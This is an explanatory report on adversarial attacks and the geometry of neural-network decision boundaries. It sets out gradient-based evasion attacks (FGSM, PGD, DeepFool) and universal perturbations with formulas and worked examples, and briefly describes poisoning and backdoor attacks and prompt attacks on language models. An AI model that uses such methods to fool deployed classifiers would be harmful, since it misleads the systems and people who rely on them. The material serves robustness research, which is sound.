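# How adversarial attacks relate to a model's decision boundary, and whether the findings hold for other kinds of model

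## What is a decision boundary, and does an attack change it?

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or an email, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "spam". Its decision boundary is the surface, in the space of all possible inputs, where the label changes. The best-known kind of adversarial attack is a deliberate, often imperceptible change to an input that makes the classifier return a wrong label. The change moves the input across the decision boundary, so how easily an attacker can fool a classifier depends largely on how close the boundary is to ordinary inputs.

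Attacks on classifiers predate deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email could get it past a linear filter and leave the message readable. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first published in 2013, extended the idea to nonlinear models. Its attacks defeated small neural networks and support vector machines (classifiers whose training places the boundary as far as possible from the training examples) trained to detect malware in PDF files. The same year, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs "adversarial examples".

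### From scores to a boundary

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. Each possible image of this size is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space.

A neural network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The logit for class i and input x is written fᵢ(x), and the label is the class with the highest logit. Suppose an image gets 4.1 for "dog", 3.6 for "cat" and 0.2 for "horse". The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives probabilities of about 61%, 37% and 1%. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so logits and probabilities give the same label and the same decision boundary.

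Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, accordingly describe a classifier as a partition of the input space into regions, with the boundary wherever two regions with different labels meet. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define it for a pair of classes i and j as the set of inputs at which the two logits are equal:

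B = { x : fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x) }

When a model has more than two classes, its decision boundary contains only the inputs where the two highest-scoring classes tie, because a tie between lower-scoring classes, such as the fourth and fifth, doesn't change the label.

Most measurements of this surface come from convolutional networks, which build up their scores from local patterns by sliding small filters across an image at each layer. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and, at each layer, mixes information between all of them in proportions it computes from the image. A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token that could come next.

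### Distance to the boundary

In this report, the margin of an input is its distance from the nearest point of the decision boundary. Textbooks also use "margin" for the gap between the two highest scores, but that gap can change while the distance stays the same. For example, multiplying every logit of a network by ten makes the gap ten times larger without moving the boundary.

The change that an attacker adds to an input is called the perturbation, δ. Researchers measure its size with a norm, most often L2 or L∞. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm (read "L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. The two norms can rank perturbations in opposite orders. Changing one value from 0 to 1 has size 1 in both norms. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.02 has an L∞ size of only 0.02 but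 an L2 size of about 1.11, so it is the smaller change in L∞ and the larger one in L2.

An attacker's budget, ε, is the largest perturbation allowed, measured in a stated norm. A robustness figure means little unless the norm and budget are reported with it.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Szegedy and colleagues posed the attack as a search for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label l:

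minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to label(x + δ) = l and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

The condition on the pixel values keeps the result a valid image. If the attacker will accept any wrong label, the exact solution is the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary, and its length is the margin (for images within the pixel limits). Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, because the problem is not convex and a search may stop at a point that is only locally optimal. Szegedy and colleagues therefore minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the classifier's loss for the label l, and searched for a suitable weight. This method gives an upper bound on the margin, because the boundary is at least as close as the point it finds, and a better search might find a closer one.

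The other common formulation fixes the budget and asks for as much damage as the budget can buy:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label, θ is the model's weights, and L is the loss, a number that rises as the probability of the correct label falls. Biggio and colleagues had already used this form for a two-class detector. They reasoned that a defender can easily catch a malicious file that only just crosses the boundary by shifting the detection threshold a little. A sensible attacker therefore goes as deep into the "harmless" region as the budget permits. They also noted that real problems add constraints. For example, an attacker cannot feasibly remove content from a malicious PDF, and adding content may change several of the detector's measurements at once.

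The margin links the two formulations. If we ignore pixel limits, a successful perturbation within budget ε exists whenever the margin, measured in the same norm, is smaller than ε. A particular algorithm may still fail to find it.

### One step, then many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a very cheap way to solve the budgeted problem under the L∞ norm, the fast gradient sign method:

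x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per input value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The method keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. An L∞ budget lets each value shift by up to ε regardless of how far the others move, so if the loss is linear near x, no other allowed change raises it more. Backpropagation computes the gradient, as in training, but here it differentiates with respect to the input, and the weights stay fixed.

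When the loss curves, a gradient taken at x soon becomes a poor guide. Projected gradient descent, the standard remedy, takes many smaller steps of size α and computes a fresh gradient at each new point. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used, the step is:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The symbol Π is the projection, which returns any point outside the budget to the nearest allowed point. For the L∞ norm, this is simple clipping. If a pixel starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, three upward steps bring it to 0.53. A fourth would bring it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. The method is called "descent" even though it raises the loss, because it descends on the negative of the loss. Mądry and colleagues ran it from many random starting points inside the budget to reduce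 the risk of getting stuck at a poor local solution. The algorithm that Biggio and colleagues published in 2013 already used a gradient step followed by a projection.

### A worked example

A linear classifier makes all of this computable by hand. Let there be two classes and 3,072 inputs between 0 and 1, and let the gap between the two logits be

F(x) = w · x + b

where every entry of w is either +0.01 or −0.01. The boundary is the flat surface F(x) = 0. Take an image with a gap of F(x) = 0.5 in favour of the correct class.

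In the L2 norm, the distance from a point to a flat surface is the gap divided by the length of w. That length is 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.554, so the margin is 0.5/0.554, about 0.90. In the L∞ norm the attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight and raises each input that has a negative one, all by the same amount ε. Every change then removes 0.01 × ε from the gap, and together they remove 3,072 × 0.01 × ε = 30.72ε. Setting that equal to 0.5 gives ε ≈ 0.0163, which is about 4 of the 255 steps between black and white on an ordinary 8-bit grey scale. (Images store whole steps. Four leave a gap of about 0.02, and five cross the boundary. Pixels already at 0 or 1 may have no room to move the required way, which raises the price a little.)

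An L2 margin of 0.90 is nearly the distance from black to white for a single value, but few people would notice a change of that length when it is spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values. Each value then changes by only 0.0163.

More generally, Goodfellow and colleagues show that if the weights have average magnitude m and there are n inputs, a perturbation of size ε aligned with the signs of the weights changes the score by εmn. This change grows in proportion to n, while the L∞ size of the perturbation does not depend on n. The change is this large because the perturbation is aligned with the weights. If each input instead moved up or down by 0.0163 at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the gap would typically change by about 0.009, roughly 1/55 of the 0.5 that the attack achieves.

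The example is also the easiest possible case for an L∞ attacker, because all the weights have the same size. If one pixel instead has a weight of 0.554 and the rest have zero, the L2 margin is still 0.90, but the L∞ margin is now 0.90 as well, so the attacker has to take that pixel most of the way from black to white. Two classifiers with identical L2 margins can therefore differ by a factor of 55 in the per-pixel change they withstand.

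Real linear models behave like the vulnerable case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear two-class model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The gradient sign method with ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%. For this kind of model the one-step method is exact, meaning that no other perturbation within the L∞ budget does more harm. The original images are nearly pure black and white, so people can still read the digits after a change of this size. This example doesn't show how far the same reasoning applies to deep networks, which are not linear.

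### Moving the input and moving the boundary

A test-time attack moves an input without changing the decision boundary. The weights θ appear in both attack formulas above, but only as constants, so the logits are the same functions of the input before and after the attack. The boundary is therefore the same surface, and every input that the attacker leaves alone keeps its label.

An attack during training changes the decision boundary itself. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call such attacks "poisoning" and call attacks that modify inputs to a finished model "evasion". A poisoning attacker might, for instance, control part of the training data. Training on poisoned data produces different weights and therefore a different boundary, which may put even an unmodified input on the wrong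 side. In a backdoor attack, the attacker both changes the boundary and modifies the input, first planting examples with a particular pattern in the training data and later adding that pattern to an input to move it across the boundary.

Adversarial training, in spite of its name, is a defence, and it too moves the boundary. The engineer trains the model on attacked inputs together with their correct labels. (The name invites confusion, since Biggio and Roli mention that some papers had used "adversarial training examples" for poisoned data.) Mądry and colleagues write the procedure as one nested problem:

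minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is a test-time attack. It changes the perturbation δ and holds the model's parameters θ fixed, so it moves the input without moving the boundary. The outer minimum then changes θ, which moves the boundary. Training alternates between these two steps thousands of times, which may be why accounts of the method often fail to distinguish them.

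Whether a malicious prompt changes a language model's decision boundary depends on what counts as the input. The model's weights stay fixed while it produces its answer, so if the input is the whole text, the prompt can be treated as another test-time attack on a fixed boundary. Usually, though, people want to know how the model handles a particular request, and the text before the request changes how the model processes it. If only the request counts as the input, the boundary varies with the text that comes before it. Vassilev and colleagues classify prompting attacks separately from evasion attacks, in a taxonomy for generative models.

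### Transfer of an attack, generalisation of a finding

Two further questions tend to run together, partly because of early vocabulary. An attack transfers when a perturbation made with one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues called this "cross model generalization", and Goodfellow and colleagues wrote of adversarial examples' "generalization across architectures". A finding about boundaries generalises when a regularity measured in some models, such as a low curvature near ordinary images, also holds in models that nobody had measured. (In most of machine learning "generalisation" means something else again, namely accuracy on new data.)

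The fact that an attack transfers to a second model doesn't guarantee that a finding about the first model's boundary also holds for the second, or vice versa. Two classifiers may both have flat boundaries close to a given image, but if the boundaries face different directions, a step that crosses one may run alongside the other and never reach it. If instead one boundary is flat and the other strongly curved, but both pass near the image on the same side, the attack transfers even though the claim about flatness fails for the second model.

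In an early study, Szegedy and colleagues attacked six small models trained on handwritten digits: three linear models, two ordinary neural networks and one model built on an autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct its input). Small perturbations reduced accuracy on the training images to zero for all six, so the decision boundary lay close to those images in every model. But when they gave one model the perturbed images made for another, it misclassified between 2% and 87% of them, depending on the pair.

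Transfer matters most to an attacker who cannot inspect the target but can train a substitute on similar data and attack that, as Biggio and colleagues did. Whether a finding generalises matters to anyone who wants to apply published measurements to a model that wasn't tested. Paiton and colleagues describe their results as holding across architectures, but their main experiments compare two convolutional residual networks. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues were more guarded in their review. They expected most of the geometric observations to carry over in principle from images to text and tabular data, provided that a norm such as L2 measures something meaningful there, and they called for more research on other kinds of data and other architectures.

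## How close is the boundary to ordinary inputs, and what shape does it have?

A linear classifier's margin can be computed with a single division, but for a deep network, researchers have to search for points on the decision boundary one at a time and infer its shape from them. Paiton and colleagues did this for an ordinarily trained image classifier and found that the boundary lay a little over 0.1 from a typical test image in the L2 norm and stayed close in dozens of mutually orthogonal directions.

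### Finding the nearest crossing

DeepFool, an algorithm that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2016, extends the linear calculation to deep networks. If the network currently assigns class i, DeepFool computes the gap between that class's logit and the logit of each rival class j:

Fⱼ(x) = fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)

It then treats each gap as if it were linear, with the gradient ∇Fⱼ(x) in place of the weights. The estimated distance to the boundary with class j is the gap divided by the length of the gradient:

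|Fⱼ(x)| / ‖∇Fⱼ(x)‖₂

The algorithm picks the class whose boundary it estimates to be closest, steps straight towards that estimated boundary, and repeats the calculation from the new point until the label changes. This would take one step on a linear classifier, but it usually takes several on a deep network because the gradient changes along the way.

The result is an upper bound on the margin, as with any search of this kind. If we ignore pixel limits, the true smallest perturbation meets the boundary at right angles. If it met the boundary at a slant, another point on the boundary would be closer to the input.

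### Looking in more than one direction

A single crossing of the boundary gives a distance but reveals almost nothing about the boundary's shape. Many papers have tried to picture the shape by projecting the input space onto a plane, but a projection can put very different images at the same point. For example, if it keeps only two of an image's 3,072 values, any two images that share those values land on the same point, however much they differ elsewhere. More elaborate projections have the same problem. Paiton and colleagues add that projections distort distances and that a point on the plane can't be mapped back to a point in the input space.

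A cross-section is more trustworthy. The researcher chooses a plane through an image and colours each point by the label the network gives it, so distances in the picture match distances between inputs. But the picture covers only two dimensions, and how the boundary looks depends heavily on the plane chosen. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show cross-sections through a single image where the boundary looks strongly curved in some planes and flat in another. In a plane spanned by two random directions, the boundary is very far from the image.

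Paiton and colleagues therefore searched for many crossings per image. For the m-th perturbation δₘ, they solved:

minimise 1/L(x + δₘ) + λ‖δₘ‖₂

subject to x + δₘ having a wrong label, every pixel value staying between 0 and 1, and δₘ · δₖ = 0 for every earlier perturbation δₖ

The first term shrinks as the loss L rises, and the program tunes the weight λ as it runs. The last condition makes each new perturbation perpendicular to all the previous ones. The first run searches for the nearest boundary crossing, the second for the nearest crossing in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on up to 50. These directions span an adversarial subspace, a set of independent directions along which the boundary is unusually close. Because the method greedily takes the shortest perturbation available at each stage, a different early choice might have produced a subspace with a closer boundary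 overall.

Even if the boundary is close along each of 50 axes, it may be farther away in the directions between them. Paiton and colleagues checked this by drawing 100 random directions inside each subspace and locating the boundary along each by binary search, which repeatedly halves the interval in which the label changes. A hundred directions seem to be enough, since ten repetitions with new random directions for one image gave an average distance of 0.0933 with a standard deviation of 0.0007. However, they reported only crossings that were valid images. They found these in at least 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinarily trained network and 60% for the adversarially trained one, and the averages may not hold for the other directions.

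### The distances

The experiment used two ResNet-50s and two WideResNet-70s, all trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. One network of each pair was adversarially trained with perturbations of size 0.5. Both designs are residual convolutional networks, which have shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. The test set was 100 images, ten from each class, that the networks classified correctly.

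The table gives the accuracy of the main pair of networks after Paiton and colleagues moved the images a fixed L2 distance along either the nearest direction they had found or the tenth.

| L2 length | Standard training, nearest direction | Standard training, tenth direction | Adversarial training, nearest direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
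| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.72% | 17.26% |

Each percentage is the network's accuracy on unperturbed images multiplied by the share of the 100 test images that kept their label, so the two decimal places suggest more precision than the data have. For example, 51.43% is 95.25% times 0.54. The standard network's boundary lay within 0.1 of 46 images, within 0.25 of 98 and within 0.5 of all 100. The adversarially trained network's boundary lay within 0.5 of 28 images, within 1 of 60 and within 2 of 97.

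A perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly over 3,072 values, changes each value by 0.0018. This is less than half of one step on an 8-bit scale, so an ordinary image file could store a perturbation of that length only if it were concentrated on fewer values.

Perhaps more surprisingly, 89 of the 100 images on the standard network changed label within 0.25 even along the tenth direction. Most images therefore had about ten mutually perpendicular directions that crossed the boundary within that distance. The search found 50 directions for every image and stopped only because Paiton and colleagues had set that limit. The distance to the boundary rose fastest over the first few directions and slowly after that. Perturbations became noticeable to the eye only beyond the fiftieth direction on the standard network, and beyond roughly the twentieth on the adversarially trained one. Between these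 directions the boundary usually receded smoothly, although in some cross-sections it was much farther away than along the directions themselves.

Paiton and colleagues take this as evidence against the earlier suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples are isolated, and against a proposal by Yu and colleagues (2019) that they come from sharp protrusions of the boundary. The results count against tiny isolated pockets, but 50 directions are less than 2% of the 3,072 available, and in a random direction through the whole space the boundary is usually far away.

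The training method affected the distance to the boundary more than the architecture did. The two ordinarily trained networks had nearly the same distances. Among the adversarially trained networks, the WideResNet's boundary was farther from the inputs, as expected from its higher accuracy under attack, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between the two training methods. The architectures compared are closely related, so the results can't show that architecture in general has little effect.

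Paiton and colleagues found a similar but less clear pattern in 500 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Distances to the boundary were larger. Moving images a distance of 2 along the nearest direction left the standard network with 1.77% accuracy and the adversarially trained one with 68.99%. For more than 95% of the images, the search found fewer than 30 directions. Most pixels in these digits are close to pure black or white, and the boundary often lies beyond the range of valid pixel values.

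### What curvature measures

A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r, so a tighter bend has a higher curvature and a straight line has zero. At a point z on a decision boundary, the plane containing the perpendicular at z and a direction v along the surface intersects the boundary in a curve. The curvature of that curve at z is the boundary's curvature in the direction v.

For a 3,072-dimensional input, there are 3,071 independent directions along the surface. The first principal direction is the one with the greatest curvature, and each later one has the greatest curvature among the directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones, up to all 3,071. The curvatures along these directions are the principal curvatures. A sphere of radius r has principal curvatures all equal to 1/r. A cylinder of radius r has one of 1/r, around its circumference, and one of zero, along its length.

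Write F for the correct class's logit minus the rival's, and H for its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from point to point. The curvature in direction v is then

κ(z, v) = − vᵀHv / ( ‖v‖² ‖∇F(z)‖ )

Dividing by the length of the gradient makes the curvature, like the boundary itself, independent of the scale of the logits.

The minus sign makes curvature positive where the boundary bends round towards the image, like the inside of a bowl, and negative where it bends away, so that the wrong class's region bulges towards the image. Suppose the margin is 0.1. If the boundary is flat, a perturbation at right angles to the direction of the nearest boundary point runs parallel to the boundary and never crosses it. If the boundary wraps around the image with a radius of 0.2 (curvature +5), the same perturbation crosses after about 0.17. If it bulges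 towards the image with a radius of 0.2 (curvature −5), any perturbation more than about 42 degrees from the direction of the nearest point misses the bulge. Positive curvature therefore lets small perturbations cross the boundary in more directions. As Paiton and colleagues note, positive curvature at the nearest boundary point has an upper limit, because if the radius of the bend were smaller than the margin, some other boundary point would be nearer.

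Paiton and colleagues computed the principal curvatures by a longer route. Close to z, they expressed the boundary as a graph, with the last input value written as a function g of the others: xₙ = g(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). The principal curvatures are the eigenvalues of a matrix called the shape operator:

S = − (I + ∇g∇gᵀ)⁻¹ H_g / √(1 + ‖∇g‖²)

Here H_g is the Hessian of g, which captures the bending, and I is the identity matrix. The other factors correct for the slope of the surface relative to the chosen coordinates. If the surface is level at z, then ∇g is zero and S is −H_g. To find the curvature inside an adversarial subspace, they restricted S to it by computing PSPᵀ, where P projects onto the subspace.

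All of this assumes a smooth surface, and most image networks don't have one. Their standard activation function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, which gives a boundary made of flat facets. As *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) points out, the curvature of such a surface is zero or undefined everywhere. Earlier studies by Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-authors dealt with this by comparing gradients at nearby points, which measures the bend across several facets. Paiton and colleagues instead trained networks with the ELU, a smoother activation function whose second derivative still jumps at zero, and reported little effect on accuracy. Their curvature results describe these smoother networks, and applying them to the usual ReLU versions means assuming that they hold there too.

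### Flat in most directions, bent in a few

Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary's curvature using 50 images and ten directions per image, or ten images and eight directions for the much larger WideResNets. Every boundary point they examined had both positive and negative principal curvatures. The boundary curved more at the crossings their search found than at points between two ordinary test images, and more within adversarial subspaces than within random ones. On the standard networks, the average curvature near images tended to be negative. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, most of all near the images.

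Some of that flattening may be a matter of scale. Curvature is measured in inverse length, so enlarging a shape eightfold divides its curvature by eight without changing its proportions. The adversarially trained network's boundary is several times farther from the images, so it is flatter relative to that distance only if its curvature fell by more than the same factor.

The boundary also cannot be one flat sheet, because moving at right angles to the direction of the nearest crossing would never reach it. Nine rival classes could supply up to nine separate flat sheets, but not 50 perpendicular crossings, so the surface must bend or fold. It is less clear how this fits with a negative average curvature, which on its own would make the boundary recede quickly. Part of the explanation may be that the curvature describes the surface at a single point, while the sampled distances cover wide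 angles, and several bulges could extend towards the image from different sides.

*Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018) had already found that the decision boundary was mostly flat in two small convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN. At the boundary points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, most principal curvatures were close to zero. The rest included both positive and negative values but leaned negative, in agreement with Paiton and colleagues.

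The strongly curved directions also recurred across images. Fawzi and colleagues pooled the most curved directions at 100 training images, kept the leading 200, and found that the boundary was unusually curved along them near images outside that set. Noise confined to these 200 directions changed far more labels than equally strong noise in the remaining directions. The share of an adversarial perturbation's length that lay within the 200 directions was 0.64 for LeNet and 0.60 for NiN, compared with 0.25 for random noise and about 0.10 for the difference between two photographs.

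This overlap is less circular than it sounds, because the smallest perturbation at any one image points straight across the boundary and is therefore perpendicular to every direction in which the boundary curves there. It can overlap with the pooled set only because some directions in which the boundary curves at some images lead across it at others.

### One perturbation for many images

Shared directions suggest that a single perturbation might fool a network on many different images, and such universal perturbations do exist. Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-authors demonstrated them in 2017. Formally, a perturbation v is universal if its length is at most some small ξ and adding it changes the label of at least a fraction 1 − δ of all images. (In this definition δ is a tolerated failure rate, unlike the perturbation δ elsewhere.)

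According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the original explanation for universal perturbations was that the directions perpendicular to the boundary are correlated across images and lie largely in a common subspace. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues turned this into a theorem for locally flat boundaries in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017). If the margin is 1 and the perpendiculars lie in m dimensions, some perturbation of length proportional to √m changes the label of most images, provided the attacker may add or subtract it as each image requires. Random noise needs a length proportional to the square root of the full input dimension. For a linear classifier with ten classes, m is nine. In deep networks, however, m is typically larger than the number of classes, and the length given by the theorem is too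 large to explain the small universal perturbations found in practice.

Their second theorem uses curvature. Suppose that an m-dimensional subspace exists in which, near almost every image, the boundary curves positively by at least κ in most directions. Then a universal perturbation exists with length at most

√( 2 ln(2/δ) / m ) / κ + 1/√κ

again with the margin as the unit of length. Take κ = 0.25, m = 100 and δ = 0.1, and assume that the curvature condition holds in nearly all directions of the subspace. The bound is then about 3, so one fixed perturbation three times as long as the margin would change the labels of about 90% of images. Under these conditions the attacker doesn't even need to search for it, because the proof works by drawing a vector at random from the subspace.

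Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this on LeNet. They averaged the curvature matrices at 100 training images, kept the most positively curved directions, and drew random vectors from the subspace they span. These vectors changed the network's labels for nearly 85% of unseen images, at a fifth of the length that random noise needs to fool it on most images. The earlier algorithm for finding universal perturbations did about as well, but needed at least 2,000 training images. Vectors from a subspace built out of perpendiculars, as in the flat account, did worse. The result also helps explain why retraining on universal perturbations gives little protection, since the subspace contains many others almost perpendicular to the ones used in training.

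They concluded that curvature governs a network's vulnerability to universal perturbations. The experiment supports a strong association, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of curvature from the effect of the boundary being close, because the directions in which the boundary curves near many inputs overlap heavily with those in which it is nearest.

A small positively curved subspace is consistent with the negative average curvature that Fawzi and colleagues and Paiton and colleagues report. A few dozen strongly positive directions barely affect an average over 3,071, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the average curvature in their subspace was clearly positive only when its dimension was low.

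### Where do adversarial examples land?

An adversarial example might sit in a small pocket of the wrong class or in the same large region as that class's ordinary members. Fawzi and colleagues tested this on CaffeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They took pairs of inputs with the same label and looked for a path between them along which the label never changed. They started with a straight line. If the label changed anywhere along it, they moved the midpoint by the smallest amount that restored the label, then repeated the process on each half.

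Fawzi and colleagues found a path for all 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. They also found one for all 1,000 pairs that included an adversarial example, and for all 1,000 that included random noise perturbed until the network assigned it the label. On average, the paths were 0.01% longer than a straight line. A photograph that the network mistakes for a puma thus appears to lie in the same connected region as photographs of real pumas, which fits with Paiton and colleagues' rejection of isolated pockets. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that they checked only closely spaced points along each path, so they could have missed a break between two points.

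The regions are connected but not convex. A randomly weighted average of two images from one region stayed inside it about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually fell outside.

The boundary curves differently when seen from an adversarial example than from an ordinary image. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the 2018 study, used the sign of the boundary's average curvature to tell the two apart. According to its text, the sign is negative near ordinary images and positive near images that a minimal perturbation has just pushed across the boundary, although the headings of its results table print the signs the other way round. The signs differ because a surface that bulges towards a point on one side curves around a point on the other. The test was right for at least 93% of images on LeNet and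 NiN. A version for ImageNet networks detected minimal perturbations with over 95% accuracy on GoogLeNet, but did worse when the perturbations were two or five times longer, so an attacker can weaken the test by going well past the boundary.

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, examined larger neighbourhoods, looking in more directions and at greater distances. The boundaries around adversarial examples again did not resemble those around ordinary images. This held even for examples from OptMargin, an attack they designed so that small further changes wouldn't restore the correct label. They cautioned that they had tested only a few attacks.

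Paiton and colleagues also recorded which wrong class lay across the boundary in each of the 50 directions. They computed the entropy of the mix, which is zero if every crossing leads to the same class and grows as the crossings spread more evenly across classes. In the ResNet-50s, adversarial training raised the entropy for images from eight of the ten classes. For deer it rose from 1.41 to 1.98, while for ships it fell from 1.74 to 1.39. They infer that adversarial training makes the classes near an image more varied and less related to visual or conceptual similarity. But in the WideResNets the entropy rose for only six classes, and for cats it rose in one design and fell in the other. The evidence is weak because they tested only ten images per class.

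Perturbations seem to become more meaningful after adversarial training. Some ships that the network mistook for cars had acquired wheel-like shapes. A perturbation's length is a poor guide to how people see the result. One ship could pass for a car at a glance after a perturbation of length 1.12, while a horse was still plainly a horse after one of length 1.2.

### Disputed measurements

Paiton and colleagues argue that several earlier studies used incorrect formulas for curvature, including work by Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-authors and by Poole and colleagues (2016). They test this on a sphere of radius r, where every principal curvature should be 1/r. With a radius of 0.1 the correct value is 10, and the formula of Poole and colleagues gave average errors of 5 in two dimensions, 2 in five dimensions and 1 in ten dimensions.

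One extra zero would produce exactly these errors. The older formula returns one value per input dimension, which is one more than the surface has, and the extra value belongs to the direction perpendicular to the surface. If the other values are all correct, the average error is 10 divided by the number of dimensions, which matches all three results. Fawzi and colleagues define the principal curvatures as the nonzero eigenvalues, which would exclude the extra zero anyway.

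The formula that Paiton and colleagues attribute to Moosavi-Dezfooli is much less accurate on the sphere, with errors in the tens of thousands at a radius of 10. As printed, it doesn't rescale the gradient to length one, and without that step the operation it uses as a projection isn't one. The papers by Fawzi and colleagues omit the same step. This may be only a notation error, in which case it doesn't affect the curvatures they reported, and Paiton and colleagues allow that the earlier values may have been correct for the cases studied. The results also agree that the average curvature is mostly negative, which suggests that any error didn't reverse the main finding.

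Paiton and colleagues' objection to how others constructed subspaces is harder to dismiss. Many studies clip pixel values to keep them valid, which changes a perturbation's direction, so perturbations that were perpendicular no longer are. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the constructions of He and colleagues and of Tramèr and colleagues (2017) on 100 MNIST images, they found no exactly perpendicular pairs after clipping. Counts of the independent directions that lead across the boundary depend on the perturbations being perpendicular, but He and colleagues' contrast between ordinary and adversarial inputs depends on this much less, because both kinds of input went through the same procedure.

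## When does an attack succeed, and when does it fail?

A test-time attack succeeds when the decision boundary lies within the attacker's budget ε and the attacker's search finds a point beyond it. The first condition means that the margin is smaller than ε in the same norm. For a given budget, this depends only on the model and the input. Whether the search succeeds also depends on the algorithm, how long it runs and what the attacker can observe.

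A failed attack leaves the label unchanged whichever condition was missing, and this has misled many researchers. They usually measure robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. A weak search raises that share just as a larger margin does.

### How large a budget does an attack need?

Let F(x) again be the gap between the correct class's logit and a rival's. If F is roughly linear near x, a small perturbation δ changes it by ∇F(x) · δ. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε can reduce the gap by at most ε‖∇F(x)‖₂, by moving straight against the gradient. With an L∞ budget, the largest reduction is ε‖∇F(x)‖₁, where the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. In general it is ε times what mathematicians call the dual norm of the gradient, written ‖·‖∗, so the budget needed is about

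ε ≈ F(x) / ‖∇F(x)‖∗

The L2 norm is its own dual, and the L∞ and L1 norms are dual to each other. DeepFool uses the L2 version of this estimate. The formula is exact for the linear example in the first section and gives the same margins, 0.90 in L2 and 0.0163 in L∞.

For a deep network, the estimate can be too large or too small. Suppose that moving a distance t along the steepest direction changes the gap to 0.5 − t + ct². The first-order estimate leaves out the ct² term and puts the boundary at 0.5. If c is −2, the boundary is at 0.31, and if c is 0.3, it is at 0.61. If c is 0.6, the gap never falls below 0.08, so there is no boundary in that direction.

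The linear estimate is usually accurate enough to use near ordinary images, which Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute to the boundary's low average curvature there. The estimate fails badly when the gradient at x poorly predicts the model's behaviour nearby. For example, if a model rounds its inputs before classifying them, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the estimated budget is infinite however close the boundary is.

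### Why does random noise rarely work?

In the linear example, a random perturbation had only about 1/55 the effect of one aligned with the weights, because the input had 3,072 dimensions. A random vector of length 1 in d dimensions typically has a component of about 1/√d along any given direction, and √3,072 is about 55. If the boundary is flat, a random perturbation must therefore be about √d times as long as the margin to cross it.

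Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this result to an attacker who is restricted to a random subspace of m dimensions but can choose the best direction inside it. They showed that this attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as the margin. If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, the perturbation is only about ten times as long as the margin, which may still be imperceptible. They also proved that the rule holds approximately for curved boundaries if the curvature multiplied by the margin is at most about 0.2 × m/d.

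This condition is strict. When m is 1% of d, the boundary can't bend more tightly anywhere than a sphere with a radius 500 times the margin. Fawzi and his co-authors couldn't measure this kind of curvature in high dimensions, so they looked at two-dimensional cross-sections, which appeared nearly flat except where the boundaries of different classes met.

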